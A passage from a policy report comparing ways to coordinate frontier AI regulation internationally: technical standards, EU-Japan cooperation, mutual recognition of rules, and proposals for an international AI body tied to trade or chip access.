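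Many international standards would need substantial changes at the second step. For example, Habuka and Socol de la Osa note that ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. A company could have excellent procedures and still misjudge a dangerous model. A standard for the AI Act's duties on systemic-risk models would also have to cover how to test a particular model and interpret the results, which experts do not yet agree on.

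European standards bodies have so far concentrated on high-risk systems, and their delays were one reason the EU postponed the rules for those systems. Developers of general-purpose models still rely on the EU Code. The Code's safety chapter would be an obvious starting point for a standard for these models. A company such as Meta could follow that standard without signing or endorsing the Code, and would be in a stronger legal position than the Code's signatories are now.

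Experts from large companies have an advantage in standards work, because meetings go on for years and participants usually depend on an employer to pay for their time. Small firms and civil society groups can rarely afford this. Safety institutes do not automatically have a seat. Each country nominates one public or private body as its ISO member, according to Scholefield and colleagues. They describe a proposal by the researcher Kristina Fort for institutes to supply that member with technical expertise. Fort also suggests that institutes write standards themselves, which would be faster but might seem less legitimate.

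CSIS found voices from the Global South "conspicuously absent" from the wider process that produced today's frontier AI rules. A seat at ISO does little for poorer countries with no frontier developers and few specialists to send. Countries outside Europe also have no vote on the European version of a standard, though Japan is gaining closer access. Its national standards committee is due to become a "Companion Standardisation Body" of CENELEC, one of the European standards bodies, according to the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026).

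A standards committee could undermine safety by agreeing on whatever its members already do. If the resulting standard accepted a weak method, authorities would have to presume that a company using it complied with the law, and replacing the standard could take years. The Commission can refuse to publish a reference to a poor standard, but it needs enough technical staff to recognise one.

American law gives standards a smaller role. State laws require developers to describe how they take standards into account, but they do not presume that developers who follow a standard comply with the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a federal law should let agencies start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. The advocacy group criticizes SB 53 as hard to update, a problem that a power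 to set standards would partly fix.

A shared vocabulary would be easier to agree on than shared test methods, and it would make a shared incident form easier to use. Habuka and Socol de la Osa propose a vocabulary for the G7 that builds on the Hiroshima code, and argue that interoperable rules would spare companies duplicate compliance costs.

### What the EU and Japan have achieved

Authorities can also work together without accepting each other's rules. The EU and Japan do so through a Digital Partnership Council, where Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission meets Japanese ministers once a year. In May 2025, the two sides were "working towards signing" an administrative arrangement on AI, according to the council's *Joint Statement of the third meeting* (2025). They also agreed to keep exchanging information about international AI governance and to extend the Hiroshima process beyond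 the G7.

A year later, the statement of the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council referred to "signing a Cooperation Arrangement" on AI research, innovation and safety. The wording leaves it unclear whether the two sides had signed or had only committed to do so. They planned to seek common positions in forums such as the United Nations and to bring more governments and companies into the Hiroshima process. They also acknowledged that they should cooperate more to improve "mutual understanding" of their AI laws.

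Neither statement provides for recognition of the other side's AI rules. A developer that had filed a Hiroshima report in Japan would still have to give the AI Office separate evidence, and signing the EU Code would give a developer no formal standing in Japan.

The EU and Japan went further on other subjects. The EU recognises Japan's protection of personal data as adequate, and by May 2026 the two had concluded talks on extending that recognition to academia and research. They were also working on possible mutual recognition of security schemes for internet-connected devices and had begun discussing the same for electronic signatures. In 2025 they were working towards an arrangement between the authorities that enforce their digital competition laws, and a year later they welcomed its completion.

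These subjects were easier because both sides had comparable requirements or authorities with similar powers. In May 2026 Japan's AI Act contained no enforceable safety duties for developers, so the EU had no equivalent duties to recognise. If Japan's planned bill passes, Japanese and European officials could compare their requirements and recognise the parts that match.

The EU and Japan could also draw on their "Early Warning Mechanism" for disruptions to semiconductor supply, which they decided in 2026 to make more practical. A similar channel for frontier AI would let one authority warn the other about a dangerous model without accepting the other's rules, although they would first have to agree on how to protect confidential information.

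The AI Office also has useful experience to share. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) urges it to publish a report on how the Code came about and to share the lessons with foreign regulators, the network of safety institutes and the OECD. This would require few resources and reveal no company's secrets. But such cooperation can easily produce more meetings and statements without changing what any authority does. A better measure of success would be whether officials had warned their counterparts about a particular model or saved a company from repeating a test.

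### Proposals for an international body

The September Call asks UN members to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". According to the text from the President of the Republic of Finland, the institution should be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The Call does not specify who would set the thresholds, whom the institution would inspect or what states would do once they met. These omissions probably made the Call easier to sign, but they leave the hardest decisions to later negotiators.

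Scholefield and colleagues describe a more definite design that Robert Trager and others (2023) proposed. An International AI Organisation would set standards and certify states that complied with them. Each state would regulate its own companies, so the organisation would not need to supervise every developer itself. To be certified, a state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states, which would give governments a commercial reason to join.

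Certifying states also has a serious weakness. A government may be lenient with a national champion, and the organisation would then have to withdraw certification from the whole country. The threat to do so would be credible against a small state but much less so against the United States, because other members would lose access to American models. If the organisation certified individual firms instead, it could exclude one careless company and let its competitors keep trading, but it would need far more access to private businesses.

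Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes using access to chips as an incentive for states to regulate AI. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor national regulation and promote access to the benefits of AI. Under a separate agreement, states without a certified regime could not import advanced chips. Belfield thinks this could work because many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has between six and 59 manufacturers.

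The agency would grow out of the safety institutes' network, starting with evaluations, then adding common safeguards, monitoring and trial inspections of data centres. Belfield thinks building such institutions could take years or decades, and accepts that the case for them would be much weaker if frontier models stopped depending on ever more computing power.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would give the safety institutes more authority. The institutes would set a computing threshold and evaluate models above it during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty is "conditional" because a pause depends on such a finding. Accredited private bodies would audit companies' security and governance, and cloud providers would report how much computing power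 their customers used.

Treaties of this kind need a way to make states comply. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Steven Hoffman and others, who found that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement mechanisms. That finding supports the designs that tie membership to trade or chips. The September Call offers members no comparable reward, and outsiders lose nothing by staying out.

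OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed a "US-led international forum", according to Lehane. It would set accepted standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. The forum would also use access as a reward, but the United States and its companies would control that access. Other governments might hesitate to rely on the forum if the United States could withhold the technology for reasons unrelated to safety.

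### Comparing the four approaches

| | Cost saved | Safety lost | Accountability | Feasibility without the US or China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | High where two regimes need the same evidence | Small if each authority asks for what is missing; large if a signature is enough | Clear if the accepting authority gets copies and can still enforce its law | Good between any governments with similar duties |
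| Technical standards | Potentially the highest, because one method could serve many markets | Moderate if a weak method gains legal protection | Weaker, because committees write the rules and regulators approve them | Good within Europe; worldwide standards need both countries' experts |
| Cooperation between authorities | Small at first | Almost none | Unchanged, because each authority enforces its own law | Good, as the EU and Japan show |
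| International body | Little at first, and possibly extra costs | Depends on whether its rules replace stricter national ones | Uncertain until states agree who can overrule it | Fair for a forum; poor for a body that can stop dangerous development |

Recognition of incident reports is the safest place to start, but it would not save developers much money because SB 53 requires just four short pieces of information in a report. Companies spend far more on testing and audits, so regulators would save them more by accepting evidence from the same outside experts. For example, Larkfield's Illinois auditor could check facts about the company's security and internal controls that the AI Office also needs. The audit would not replace an outside evaluation under the EU Code, because the auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, while the evaluator tests what its model can do.

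Governments may also need to accept each other's tests because they cannot all get the same access to models. Scholefield and colleagues cite Marta Ziosi and others, who argue that some institutes may be able to run the most sensitive evaluations only on models developed in their own country. If so, a European regulator might have to rely on American tests of American models. It should insist on seeing the method and the main results, and keep the right to ask the developer for more.

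Without the US government, recognition, common standards and cooperation would be harder but still useful. The EU, Japan and South Korea can coordinate the evidence they require from American companies that sell in their markets. China's absence leaves a larger gap in practice, because its developers have made fewer international promises and release models that people elsewhere can download. Recognition among other governments would not give them information about how those models were trained or tested.

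An international body with the power to pause development would need both the United States and China to take part. Scholefield and colleagues say this about the treaty they propose. Trade-based designs face the same problem, because a club without the United States could not cut outsiders off from most of the leading models and chips. Its members could still refuse to buy from developers that failed their standards, as the EU already can, but they could not stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model and using it at home.
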